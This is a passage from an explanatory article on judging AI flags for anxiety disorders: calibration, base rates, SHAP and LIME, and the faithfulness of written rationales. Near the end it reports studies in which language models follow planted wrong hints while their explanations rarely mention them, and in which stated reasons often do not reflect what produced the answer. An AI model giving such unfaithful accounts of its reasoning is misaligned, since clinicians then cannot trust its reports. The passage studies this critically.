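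The PPV also depends on the cut-off the developer chooses. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 120 have GAD, Aktürk and colleagues estimate that lowering the cut-off from 10 to 7 would catch 96 of the 120 instead of 77, but would raise false alarms from 79 to 194. The lower cut-off may therefore suit screening better than diagnosis.

### Calibration

A probability such as 0.78 gives more information than a yes or no if it is calibrated. A system is calibrated if 78% of the people to whom it gives 0.78 have GAD, and the same match holds for its other probabilities. Developers check this with people whose data they did not use in training. They group people with similar probabilities and compare the average probability in each group with the share who have GAD. If only 60 of 100 people with probabilities near 0.78 have it, the system's probabilities are too high in that range.

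A system with a good area under the curve (AUC) can still be poorly calibrated, since halving every probability would turn 0.78 into 0.39 without changing the AUC. Even a well-calibrated system may not be useful. In a clinic where 20% of clients have GAD, a system that gave every client a probability of 0.20 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the therapist identify which clients have it.

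Calibration also applies only to the label the model learned. If the label was a GAD-7 score of 10 or more, a calibrated 0.78 means 78% of people given that probability score 10 or more, and perhaps fewer than half of those have GAD. A system can also be calibrated overall but not for particular groups, for example if it overestimates the risk for women and underestimates it for men by similar amounts.

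### Adjusting 0.78 to another setting

A calibrated probability includes the base rate of the population in which the model learned it. Suppose that 20% of the people in the training data had GAD, but only 5% of this therapist's clients do. The therapist, or preferably the software, can replace one base rate with the other in four steps:

1. Convert the output to odds: 0.78 / 0.22 = 3.55.
2. Divide by the odds of GAD in the training data, 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The result, 14.2, is the likelihood ratio, or how strongly the client's data favour GAD.
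3. Multiply by the odds of GAD among the therapist's clients, 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. The result is 0.75.
4. Convert back to a probability: 0.75 / 1.75 = 0.43.

So the client's chance of having GAD is about 43%, and "probable GAD" is no longer accurate. In a clinic where 30% of clients have GAD, a client with the same output would have an 86% chance.

The adjustment assumes that the original probabilities were well calibrated. If only 60% of the people given a probability of 0.78 in the original population had GAD, the correct starting odds are 1.5 rather than 3.55, and the adjusted probability falls from 43% to 24%.

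Adjusting the base rate also assumes that symptom patterns are the same in both settings, both among people with GAD and among people without it. The GAD-7 results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Changing only the base rate in the primary care figures to 31% gives an expected 69% of positive results being correct, but the study of pregnant and postpartum women found 42%. The women without GAD differed from primary care patients without GAD, and changing the base rate can't correct for that, so a developer would have to test the system again in the new setting.

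Even when both assumptions hold, the therapist needs two base rates, one for the training data and one for their own setting. The developer has to supply the first, which may be artificial because developers sometimes train on equal numbers of people with and without a disorder. If nobody corrected for that, an output of 0.78 would correspond to only a 16% probability of GAD in a setting where 5% of clients have it.

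The therapist has to estimate the other base rate, which is seldom known exactly. The client's chance of having GAD would be 37% with a base rate of 4%, roughly that of the general US population, and 78% with a base rate of 20%, as at the Pennsylvania clinic in the DSM-5 field trials. The estimate can also count the same evidence twice. If a service accepts only people who score 10 or more on the GAD-7, its high base rate already reflects that score, and a model that uses the score again will exaggerate the chance of GAD.

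### Ambiguous symptoms and unfamiliar clients

A probability near 0.5 can arise for two reasons. One is that the training data may include many people like the client, about half of whom had GAD. Her symptoms are then ambiguous, and adding more people with the same kinds of data would not resolve the ambiguity. Machine-learning researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. A new fact about her, such as whether her worry began before her low mood, could still reduce it.

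Alternatively, the training data may include hardly anyone like her, so the model has little basis for any probability. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and developers can reduce it by collecting data from more people like her. It would affect the speech models trained only on people whose first language was English if they were used with a client who speaks English as a second language. A therapist has reason to ask more questions when symptoms are ambiguous, and to give the output less weight, however decisive it looks, when the training data includes few people like the client.

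A single probability doesn't show how much the result depends on the particular model used, so some developers build an ensemble, a set of models trained on slightly different samples of the data or from different random starting points. Suppose five models give one client probabilities of 0.76, 0.77, 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80, and another client 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Both average 0.78, but the second client's result depends much more on which model the developer used. With a language model, a developer can get a similar spread by running the same transcript several times, because these models usually generate words partly at random. Clinicians may or may not find a plot of the spread helpful.

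A narrow spread shows that the models agree, but they can all be wrong. If nobody checked the thyroids of the people in the training data, every model in the ensemble may learn that palpitations, restlessness and poor sleep point to GAD. All five could then give a client with an overactive thyroid a 0.95 probability of GAD. Repeated runs of one language model are even less independent, since they share all of its training. Lin's experiment with reversed answer letters showed that rewording the instructions is a harder test than repeated runs.

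A model can also give its most extreme probabilities for the kinds of clients it has least data on. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, so an unusual combination of high values can produce a total of 4, which converts to a probability of 0.98, even if nobody in the training data had that combination. Software can guard against this by measuring how much a client's data differ from the training data and warning the therapist when the difference is large. But it can compare only the inputs it has, so if thyroid function isn't one of them, a client with an overactive thyroid may look typical.

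### When the system withholds its output

A system can withhold a doubtful probability, which developers call selective prediction. For example, a developer might set a rule that the system shows nothing if the probability is between 0.35 and 0.65, or if the models in an ensemble give very different probabilities. A stricter rule makes the remaining outputs more accurate but leaves more clients without one. These rules don't catch confident mistakes, such as a probability near 1 for a client who doesn't have GAD.

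The case for abstention usually rests on simulations, which assume that a clinician who gets no output from an AI system will decide as well as one who has no such system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, first version 2025, revised 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause it, alone or together. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely each cause was and chose from three treatments, one for each cause.

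Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. At that point the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of some of them. The researchers chose which 28 of the 135 predictions to withhold by comparing the model's output with the known diagnoses. About nine in ten of those 28 were wrong. The results below cover only the conditions those 28 predictions applied to.

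| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed a treatment and did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got a treatment they did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Seeing mostly wrong predictions made the clinicians less accurate. Withholding those predictions restored some of their accuracy, leaving it 7 points lower than without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Unnecessary treatment also returned to its original level. But clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the patients who needed a treatment, about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions. This was significantly more than the 31% they failed to treat without AI.

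Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral by the system as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not mean this, but that may not have been enough. Or the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test that difference for significance, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

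The comparison with unaided work calls for some caution because clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. However, real systems don't have the right answers, so they would be worse at selecting what to withhold.

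Nobody in the experiment was assessing anxiety, and a therapist can return to a question the next week, which a hospital doctor often can't. Still, the experiment's design resembles a system that flags several disorders at once. If such a system displayed "depression: likely" and left GAD blank, a therapist might stop considering GAD. A message such as "GAD not assessed: date of onset missing" would at least show the therapist that GAD is still an open question and what to ask, although the experiment did not test messages that give a reason.

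### Percentages, frequencies and intervals

A percentage is compact, but it doesn't show which group it describes. Readers can easily mistake "82% specificity" for an 82% chance that a flag is right. Natural frequencies, which are counts of people in an imagined group, make that mistake harder. Aktürk and colleagues use both formats. In their tables, the PPV of the GAD-7 at a 12% base rate is 0.48. In their summary for lay readers, 120 of 1,000 people have GAD. Of the 156 who score above the cut-off, 77 have the disorder and 79 don't. The counts take up more room, but they also show the base rate and the 43 people with GAD whom the questionnaire misses.

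A coloured scale can also mislead if its midpoint does not represent an even chance. Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians scores from 0 to 100 on a bar that ran from "unlikely" to "likely", after rescaling them so that 50 was the model's threshold for every condition. A clinician could easily have mistaken a score of 50 for a 50% probability.

A therapist who sees an interval around a probability needs to know what kind of uncertainty it covers. The 95% interval for the GAD-7's pooled sensitivity, 56% to 72%, covers uncertainty about the average across studies. Sensitivity in individual studies ranged from 9% to 91%, which is a better guide to what one clinic might find. For the invented client, an interval around 43% would have to reflect uncertainty about calibration and the base rate. The overconfidence in the earlier example would lower her chance of GAD to 24%, while a base rate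 of 12% instead of 5% would raise it to 66%.

For her, a clear display might read: "Of 100 clients at this service with a result like this, about 43 have GAD and 57 do not. This assumes that 5% of clients here have GAD. It does not take date of onset into account." The missing date of onset matters most. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, a third of the patients who scored 10 or more had had symptoms for less than six months. This client has been worrying for four months, which is too short for a DSM diagnosis of GAD unless the therapist learns that the worry began earlier than she first said.

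## Explanations that rank the inputs behind a flag

Feature attribution is a common way to show which facts about the invented client produced the probability on her flag. It divides the model's score among the inputs, giving each a positive or negative share. The screen usually shows these shares as bars, with the longest at the top. A therapist can then see, for example, that palpitations raised the score and by how much.

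### How to divide a score among inputs

The best-known method comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to predictive models under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). For one client it works like this:

1. Start with the model's average score over a comparison group, before entering anything about the client.
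2. Enter her inputs one at a time and note how much each one changes the score.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the inputs.
4. Average the changes for each input. That average is its share.

The order matters because inputs can overlap. Palpitations may raise a score a lot on their own but hardly at all once the model has a record of panic attacks. In symbols, the share of input i is a sum over every group S of inputs that leaves out i:

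φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

F is the full set of inputs, |F| is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the average score the model would give a person if it had only the group of inputs S for them. The last bracket is the change in that score when input i is added to S. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The number of groups doubles with each extra input. The French student model has 59 inputs and therefore more than 500 quadrillion groups, so software has to estimate the shares from a sample.

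Lundberg and Lee prove that only this way of assigning shares to the inputs satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the client's score and the average score. An absent input must get no share. If a developer changes the model so that an input contributes at least as much as before, its share must not fall.

For logistic regression with independent inputs, the long formula shrinks to a short one:

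φ(i) = coefficient of i × (the client's value − the average value)

It applies to the score before the model converts it to a probability. That score is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds.

### The invented client's shares

Suppose a logistic regression with five inputs produced the client's "probable GAD, 0.78". The coefficients and averages below are also invented. Yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so an average of 0.50 for poor sleep means half of the comparison group sleep badly.

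| Input | Her value | Average | Coefficient | Share (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 score | 13 | 5 | 0.20 | +1.60 |
| Poor sleep | 1 | 0.50 | 1.10 | +0.55 |
| Palpitations | 1 | 0.20 | 0.625 | +0.50 |
| GP visits this year | 5 | 2 | 0.10 | +0.30 |
| Depression diagnosis | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | −0.30 |

The average score is −1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.20. Adding the five shares gives 1.26, or 0.78.

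The shares add up in log-odds but not in percentage points. If the therapist sets palpitations to the average, the probability falls by 10 points, from 0.78 to 0.68. Setting sleep to the average as well lowers it to 0.55. If the therapist starts with sleep instead, the probability falls to 0.67, and palpitations then account for 12 points rather than 10. A chart in percentage points therefore has to average over the orders, and its bars won't match the change the therapist sees after setting a single input to the average.

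The table is useful mainly as a list of things to verify. More than half of the upward push comes from the GAD-7, so the therapist should go through those seven answers with her first. A share of 1.60 multiplies the odds by about 5, but the factor estimated from the primary care data was about 3 for scores between 10 and 14, so this model may be weighting her score too heavily. Without palpitations and poor sleep, the model's estimate would drop from fairly confident to close to 50%, so the blood test matters a great deal if an overactive thyroid might be causing both.

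However, 0.55 is not her chance of GAD if an overactive thyroid caused her palpitations, because it could also have raised her GAD-7 score, which the calculation left at 13. The table also doesn't show what caused the palpitations. It has no rows for how long she has worried or how many things she worries about, because the model has no such inputs. A missing row is different from a share of zero, which would mean that the model had the input and it made no difference for her. Even the reassuring −0.30 means little if nobody has asked her about depression.

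### Correlated inputs and the choice of baseline

The short formula requires inputs that vary independently, and in mental health they seldom do. People who sleep badly tend to score higher on the GAD-7, and people with palpitations often go to their GP because of them. When inputs are related, the developer has to choose what values to use for those the calculation has not yet entered. An interventional calculation uses values from the comparison group, regardless of which of the client's inputs have already been entered. A conditional calculation uses values typical of people who resemble the client on the inputs entered so far. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the two calculations answer different questions and agree only when the inputs are independent.

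Interventional and conditional calculations can divide credit very differently. Suppose a clinic collects two anxiety questionnaires whose scores correlate at 0.8, the model uses only the GAD-7, and a client is equally far above average on both. An interventional calculation would give the GAD-7 all the credit, 1.60. A conditional one would give it 0.96 and the unused questionnaire 0.64, because a high score on one predicts a high score on the other. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) has a similar example, in which an input with a coefficient of zero gets as much credit as one the model uses. A therapist reading a chart of the conditional values could spend time checking answers that had no effect on the flag.

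Interventional shares avoid this, but computing them requires running the model on combinations that no real client could have, such as a GAD-7 total of 2 with one answer worth 3. A complex model's output for such a case may be meaningless. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both approaches have serious problems. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) find that the many versions in use give such different results that the proof of a single correct division loses its meaning. The interventional version seems better for a therapist deciding which facts to verify, because it gives no share to inputs the model ignores.

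Shares also depend on the comparison group, or baseline. If the software compared the invented client with people already referred for anxiety, whose average GAD-7 score might be 12, her score of 13 would get a share of +0.20 instead of +1.60, making her questionnaire look almost irrelevant. If it compared her with someone who scored 0, the share would be +2.60. All three charts would be correct. The probability would stay at 0.78 in each because the starting score would move by the same amount in the opposite direction.

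Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, caution that the "average" patient may not resemble anyone a clinician typically sees. For a yes-or-no input such as sleep problems, the average is usually a fraction, which no real person can have. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) recommends comparing the client with many real people and averaging the results. For a linear model this gives the same shares as a comparison with the average person, but for other models it may not. With either method, the chart has to name the comparison group, or the therapist can't interpret the length of the bars.

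### When methods disagree

The main alternative to SHAP is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The software makes many altered copies of a client's data, for example by deleting words from a transcript, and runs the diagnostic model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and displays the linear model's largest coefficients. In the paper's illustration, sneezing and a headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The linear model approximates the diagnostic model only for data close to this client's, and the approximation can be poor. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the procedure also has its own sources of uncertainty, which a list of coefficients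 doesn't show.

SHAP, LIME and similar methods often rank the inputs behind the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often run into such disagreements. They then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs, none of it medical. The methods disagreed as much or more when explaining a neural network as when explaining logistic regression. Disagreement was especially strong for text, the kind of data closest to a therapy transcript. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. This is a strict test, because two methods can pick many of the same words but order them differently. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well on photographs.

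Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they resolve such conflicts. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A therapist normally sees only one chart, so does not see the conflict.

Even a single method can give unstable results. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a model fixed and grouped one of its numerical inputs into bands, as a clinic might record "moderate" instead of a GAD-7 score of 13. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of cases, but up to 94% had a large change in their SHAP shares with no change of class. The order of the inputs was more stable than the size of their shares. With LIME, rerunning the method changed the ranking more than the bands did. The experiment covered one dataset and one type of model, and it did not test whether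 such changes would alter anyone's decision. The results suggest that a therapist can trust the order of the inputs more than the exact size of their shares.

### Inputs that a clinician cannot use

An accurate ranking doesn't help a clinician who can't tell what the inputs mean. In *Exploring Acoustic Correlates of Depression and Preliminary Screening Models*, Seok, Shin and Bae (2025) extracted 6,553 measurements from the voices of 52 people, 23 of whom had major depression. The measurement that SHAP ranked as most influential was, according to the paper, the slope of the sixth mel-frequency cepstral coefficient, one of a set of numbers that summarize how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies. A therapist can't hear that slope in a client's voice, ask about it or judge whether a cold or a cheap microphone has altered it, although the researchers call their explanations transparent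 and clinically interpretable.

The model being explained was also weak. Its AUC on new cases was 0.60, and it classified 9 of 16 people correctly. SHAP can produce a clear chart even for a model that is barely better than chance, so the chart is not evidence that the model works.

Inputs with familiar names can be nearly as hard to use. In the student model, Nemesure and colleagues found that even the leading inputs had small SHAP values, because the predictions drew on many inputs. A list of the top six would leave out much of what produced a student's score. Marijuana use also pushed the prediction towards GAD more strongly in students who were overweight, and a single bar can't show that interaction.

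Time is another obstacle. In the position paper *From Explainability to Action*, Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025) argue that a SHAP plot in a 15-minute consultation is just more data to interpret. They propose having a language model turn SHAP's shares into prose, and report no experiment. The prose would be quicker to read, but any fault in the shares would carry over.

### Can an explanation made afterwards justify a flag?

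SHAP and LIME are post hoc methods, which use a separate calculation to explain a prediction after the model has made it. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022) argue in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* that such methods can't tell a clinician why the model made its prediction for an individual patient. They take the technical part of the argument from Ghassemi and colleagues, who hold that no reliable test can distinguish an explanation specific to the patient from one that reflects how the model works in general.

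McCradden and colleagues add that bad explanations are harder to detect in psychiatry. Any doctor can see the mistake if a system reports a collapsed lung and its explanation highlights the patient's shoulder on the X-ray. But if a system predicts a high suicide risk and cites "history of suicidality", the clinician has no objective way to establish that this history matters to the patient's present state. "Poor sleep" on a GAD flag has the same weakness, because a therapist who confirms that the client sleeps badly can easily mistake that for confirming the diagnosis. McCradden and colleagues also cite evidence that clinicians tend to use explanations to justify their decisions. Experiments, including one on choosing antidepressants, have examined whether explanations lead clinicians to accept wrong outputs.

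One reply is that the strength of the technical objection depends on the model. With the logistic regression above, the client's shares follow exactly from her own data and the coefficients, so they are specific to her. The objection is much stronger for a large neural network, where the shares are estimates that vary with the method used.

Defenders of post hoc methods also point to the faults these methods expose. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME revealed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. They also cite a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers happened to predict the diagnosis, a fault that would be hard to notice without seeing the ID in an explanation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes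 a moderate position and treats explanations as signals to use alongside validation and other checks. McCradden and colleagues mention others who value explanations for informed consent and legal accountability.

These replies make a good case for using explanations to find faults, but finding a fault is easier than justifying a diagnosis. One chart can be enough to discredit a flag, for instance if it shows that the number of GP visits accounts for most of the score. A chart can support a flag only if it describes the model correctly and the facts in it favour GAD over the client's other possible conditions. Even knowing each input's exact share of the score doesn't establish that the facts favour GAD. A therapist can therefore reasonably reject a flag because of its attribution, but needs evidence from the interview to accept one.

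### A model built from readable parts

Developers can avoid post hoc explanation by keeping the model's calculation readable, as the TIFU framework recommends, though this may make the model less accurate. Nemesure and colleagues combined six kinds of model and got an AUC about 0.08 higher, averaged over depression and GAD, than an ordinary logistic regression on the same data.

PrISM, a Danish model, shows what the alternative looks like. Kelly, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction*, designed it for a national service that provides cognitive behavioural therapy online. It has 91 inputs, mostly answers to questionnaires on depression, general anxiety, panic, social anxiety and phobias, along with facts such as education and earlier diagnoses. The calculation has two stages:

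1. The model multiplies each answer in a questionnaire by a learned weight and adds up the results. This gives a score for that questionnaire, much like the usual total except that some answers count for more than others.
2. For each treatment option, it multiplies these scores and the other facts by a further set of weights, adds them up, and converts the totals into probabilities that sum to 1.

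The clinician sees the strongest inputs for and against each option and can open a questionnaire score to see which answers produced it. The explanation uses the same weights as the prediction, so the two can't diverge. The system estimates how uncertain its probabilities are by repeating the prediction with some weights randomly switched off.

For one patient in the paper, the model rated panic treatment most likely, with depression treatment a close second. The patient's panic questionnaire was the main reason for panic treatment and the main reason against depression treatment, while the depression questionnaire was the main reason for depression treatment. Because this explanation compares the two options directly, a therapist can use it to decide what to ask next.

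However, PrISM could not have flagged the invented client for GAD, because it chooses only among treatments for depression, panic, social phobia and specific phobia. Kelly and colleagues trained it to predict which treatment the service's psychologists chose after reading the questionnaires and interviewing the patient. They used 801 patients for training and 267 for testing, which makes 1,068, though the paper's abstract gives 1,088. PrISM's balanced accuracy was 79%, which is the percentage of patients it classified correctly in each of the four groups, averaged across the groups. It did worst on social phobia, where it matched the psychologists for 45 of 64 patients and chose depression for 13.

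That accuracy measures how well the model agreed with the psychologists, who had used most of the same questionnaire answers. The model also used the type of treatment each patient had applied for, which was one of its strongest inputs for depression. Part of its accuracy may therefore come from reproducing how this clinic's psychologists interpret the questionnaires and from relying on which treatment patients applied for.

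Readable parts of an explanation can also mislead. Training left almost all the GAD-7's weight on two questions, about trouble relaxing and being unable to stop worrying. Someone who answered "nearly every day" to only the other five would score 15 on the ordinary GAD-7 but close to zero on the learned version. A therapist who saw a low bar labelled "GAD-7" would probably misread it. The ranking of inputs also varied when Kelly and colleagues trained the model 30 times. For depression, the top input was the depression questionnaire in 21 runs and an earlier diagnosis of depression in the other nine. The researchers acknowledge that an update could therefore change the explanations for similar patients and confuse clinicians. They did not test the model with clinicians in that paper, though its users were later interviewed about it.

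### Changing an input to see what happens

A therapist may find it more natural to ask what would have changed the result. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe charts that show how the result changes when one input varies and the rest stay the same. A partial dependence plot shows the average effect across patients, and an individual conditional expectation plot draws a line for each patient. In a what-if display, the therapist changes one of a client's answers and the software recalculates the probability.

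A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change that would have removed the flag. Suppose the invented client's system flags everyone with a probability of 0.50 or above. If her GAD-7 score had been 6 instead of 13, her probability would have been 0.47. If she had slept well and had no palpitations, it would have been 0.39. Both explanations are correct, and the developer decides which one the therapist sees. The second is more useful for this client because it draws attention to two symptoms that a thyroid problem could explain, while the first draws attention to her GAD-7 answers.

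What-if displays can only vary the inputs their model uses. The therapist can't enter a duration of four months or an abnormal thyroid result, because this model uses neither. The results also don't predict the effects of treatment. A sleeping pill might remove the patient's poor sleep and lower the probability to 0.54 without affecting her worry.

The model's response to the depression input can conflict with clinical reasoning. Changing that input from no to yes raises her probability of GAD from 0.78 to 0.91, because the two disorders often occur together in the training data. But if the therapist learned that she worries only while she is depressed, she would not meet the DSM criteria for a separate diagnosis of GAD. Entering the depression diagnosis would then strengthen the flag even though the therapist had a reason to reject it.

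## Explanations that quote the client or give written reasons

A bar chart can show only the inputs its model uses, so the invented client's chart had no row for how long she has worried. A language model that processes the whole transcript can cite anything she said, and it gives its reasons in sentences. A reason such as "She cannot switch off from worry about her job" is easier to use than a score such as "+0.50 for palpitations". It is also easier to believe, even if it doesn't describe what produced the flag.

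### How a system writes a reasoned flag

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The system takes a transcript of the conversation, with each remark marked as the therapist's or the client's.
2. It searches a diagnostic manual for the passages most similar to the conversation and gives them to the language model along with the transcript. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation.
3. The model matches the client's remarks to the criteria in those passages.
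4. The model names a disorder and writes a rationale, an explanation in sentences that cites the remarks and the criteria.

*Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy* (Ozgun, Donatelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that was tested without real clients. In each run, one language model played three parts. As the therapist, it asked the 23 questions of a DSM-5 screening questionnaire in conversation. As the client, it answered according to a written profile, such as one for a person with PTSD, without naming the disorder. As the diagnostician, it received the transcript and the five most similar DSM-5 passages, then wrote a diagnosis, a rationale and a treatment recommendation. The researchers designed the rationale to cite remarks for and against each criterion.

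The search can narrow the range of diagnoses before the model writes anything. A conversation full of worry resembles the manual's text on GAD more than its text on adjustment disorder, which is largely about stressful events and timing. If all five retrieved passages concern anxiety disorders, the model has to rely on its training to cover adjustment disorder or leave it out.

Ozgun and colleagues generated 8,000 conversations, 2,000 with each of four models, and compared the diagnoses with the clients' profiles. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most cases of a disorder and rarely diagnoses it in anyone else. For anxiety, which they scored separately from panic disorder and social anxiety, the scores ranged from 79% to 88%. For adjustment disorder, the main alternative diagnosis for the invented client, three of the four models scored below 3% and the best scored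 40%. The models often diagnosed depression instead. The researchers suggest that the questionnaire lacks the detail about context and timing needed to distinguish such conditions. Even the high scores may overstate the system's accuracy, because the model that made each diagnosis had also written the client's answers.

To assess the explanations, the researchers picked one transcript per model at random and counted features of the model's rationale. GPT-4.1 Nano attached 29 symptom tags but quoted nothing and cited no criteria. Qwen-QWQ attached 11 tags, quoted the client four times and worked through the criteria in a numbered list. These counts measure how much a rationale gives a therapist to check, but not whether it is correct, and no clinician reviewed the rationales.

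### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose the invented client's flag came with this sentence: "The client said 'I can't switch off about the job', which meets criterion B, so GAD is probable." This one sentence contains three claims, and a therapist has to check each differently: she said those words, the words satisfy criterion B, and they are part of why the system produced the flag.

The quotation is the easiest to check, because a person or a simple program can look for it in the transcript. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), which deals with simulated interviewees, requires the evidence for a claim to be one unbroken passage, copied word for word, that refers to the same period as the claim. Cases that can't be decided go to a human reviewer. An exact quotation can still mislead if it stops too early. If the client had actually said "I can't switch off about the job on Sunday nights", the shorter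 version would pass a word-for-word check. Transcription software may also have got her words wrong, so the therapist needs a link to that moment in the recording.

Clinicians can disagree about which criterion a quotation matches. "I can't switch off" could describe worry that is hard to control, restlessness, trouble falling asleep, or the brooding that often accompanies depression. *PIFU* (Priyadarshana, Senanayake and Liang) gives the example of a social media post that reads "my biggest problem be overthinking everything". Both of the explanations that language models wrote for the post link overthinking to major depression. One cites the DSM-5 as support, although rumination is not among the manual's nine criterion symptoms for depression. A clinician could as easily match the post to GAD.

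A well-structured rationale can still match symptoms to diagnostic criteria incorrectly. Ozgun and colleagues present Qwen-QWQ's rationale as the ideal, but it cited three weeks of hearing voices to support a diagnosis of provisional schizophreniform disorder, a psychotic illness that is shorter than schizophrenia. The DSM requires at least a month for that diagnosis. The format did help, since a reader can find the mistake only because the rationale gives the duration. A rationale like Llama 4's, which stated only that the symptoms were consistent with the DSM's criteria, would have hidden it.

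The claim about what caused the flag is different, because a therapist can't check it against the transcript or the manual at all.

### Testing whether the stated reasons mattered

A rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it accurately describes what produced the output. A therapist can judge plausibility by reading the rationale, but testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the system, usually one that removes or changes the evidence the rationale cites.

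For the invented client, a developer could delete "I can't switch off about the job" from the transcript and run the system again. If the probability stayed at 0.78, the remark probably had little to do with the flag, even if the rationale quoted it prominently. The developer could also change "I wasn't like this before the summer" to "I wasn't like this before my twenties", which should raise the probability if the system takes duration into account. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a related test, in which a second model predicts from the rationale how the first will answer a changed question. A more faithful rationale should make those predictions more accurate.

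The clinical results so far come from medical licensing questions, not therapy transcripts. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 questions to three commercial models from 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each step in a model's stated reasoning, they blanked out the matching part of the question and asked again. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the models produce an answer first and a justification afterwards.

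Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made correct answers wrong. This finding is weak because ChatGPT had answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly, so its correction rate rests on only eight questions. All three models also became slightly less accurate overall when steps were missing.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on 150 questions with six models, most of them smaller. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. About 23% of the removals changed the answer. For symptoms the rate was 19%, the lowest of the categories reported. This matters for GAD because a rationale for it would consist mostly of symptoms.

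These percentages probably understate how much of the cited evidence the models used. A client with five of the six symptoms in criterion C still meets it after a developer removes any one of them, so the model's answer should not change. Similarly, a test that recorded only "flag" or "no flag" would class the invented client's palpitations as unused, because removing them lowers her probability in the logistic regression but leaves it above 0.50. Developers can avoid this by recording the change in probability and by removing related pieces of evidence together.

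Random variation has the opposite effect on the results. When Bolla and colleagues asked the same question ten times without removing anything, the models did not always give the same answer, so some of the changes after a removal may be random. Removals changed 40% of wrong answers but only 21% of right ones, which the researchers call a paradox. They suspect that the models reach many right answers by shortcuts. Random variation could also explain the difference, because low-confidence answers are more likely both to be wrong and to change for any reason.

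The stated reasons also varied when the answer stayed the same. Across repeated runs of one model, the lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14%, though different wording for the same idea may account for part of this. Two different models agreed on 81% of answers on average but shared just 9% of their reasons. A therapist who gets the same diagnosis from a second system therefore hasn't confirmed the first system's rationale.

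Afolabi and colleagues found clearer evidence of unfaithful rationales when they added a hint to the question, such as "The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the models followed it 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned it in their explanations, but Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases. A client's file can contain similar hints. If the GP's referral letter reads "possible anxiety disorder", a system might adopt that diagnosis and justify it with quotations from the session. The quotations would then look to the therapist like independent support for the GP's guess.

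Some developers try to make the clinical criteria part of the calculation instead of adding them afterwards. *A Cross Attention Approach to Diagnostic Explainability Using Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Dalal, Tilwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that compares phrases in online posts with each of the nine questions in a depression questionnaire before it makes a prediction. In one example, the phrases it highlighted answered five of the nine questions, while those highlighted by a standard model answered one. The questions influence the output, but later parts of the network combine the nine comparisons, so the highlighting still doesn't show how much each phrase counted towards the prediction.

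### Which formats clinicians prefer

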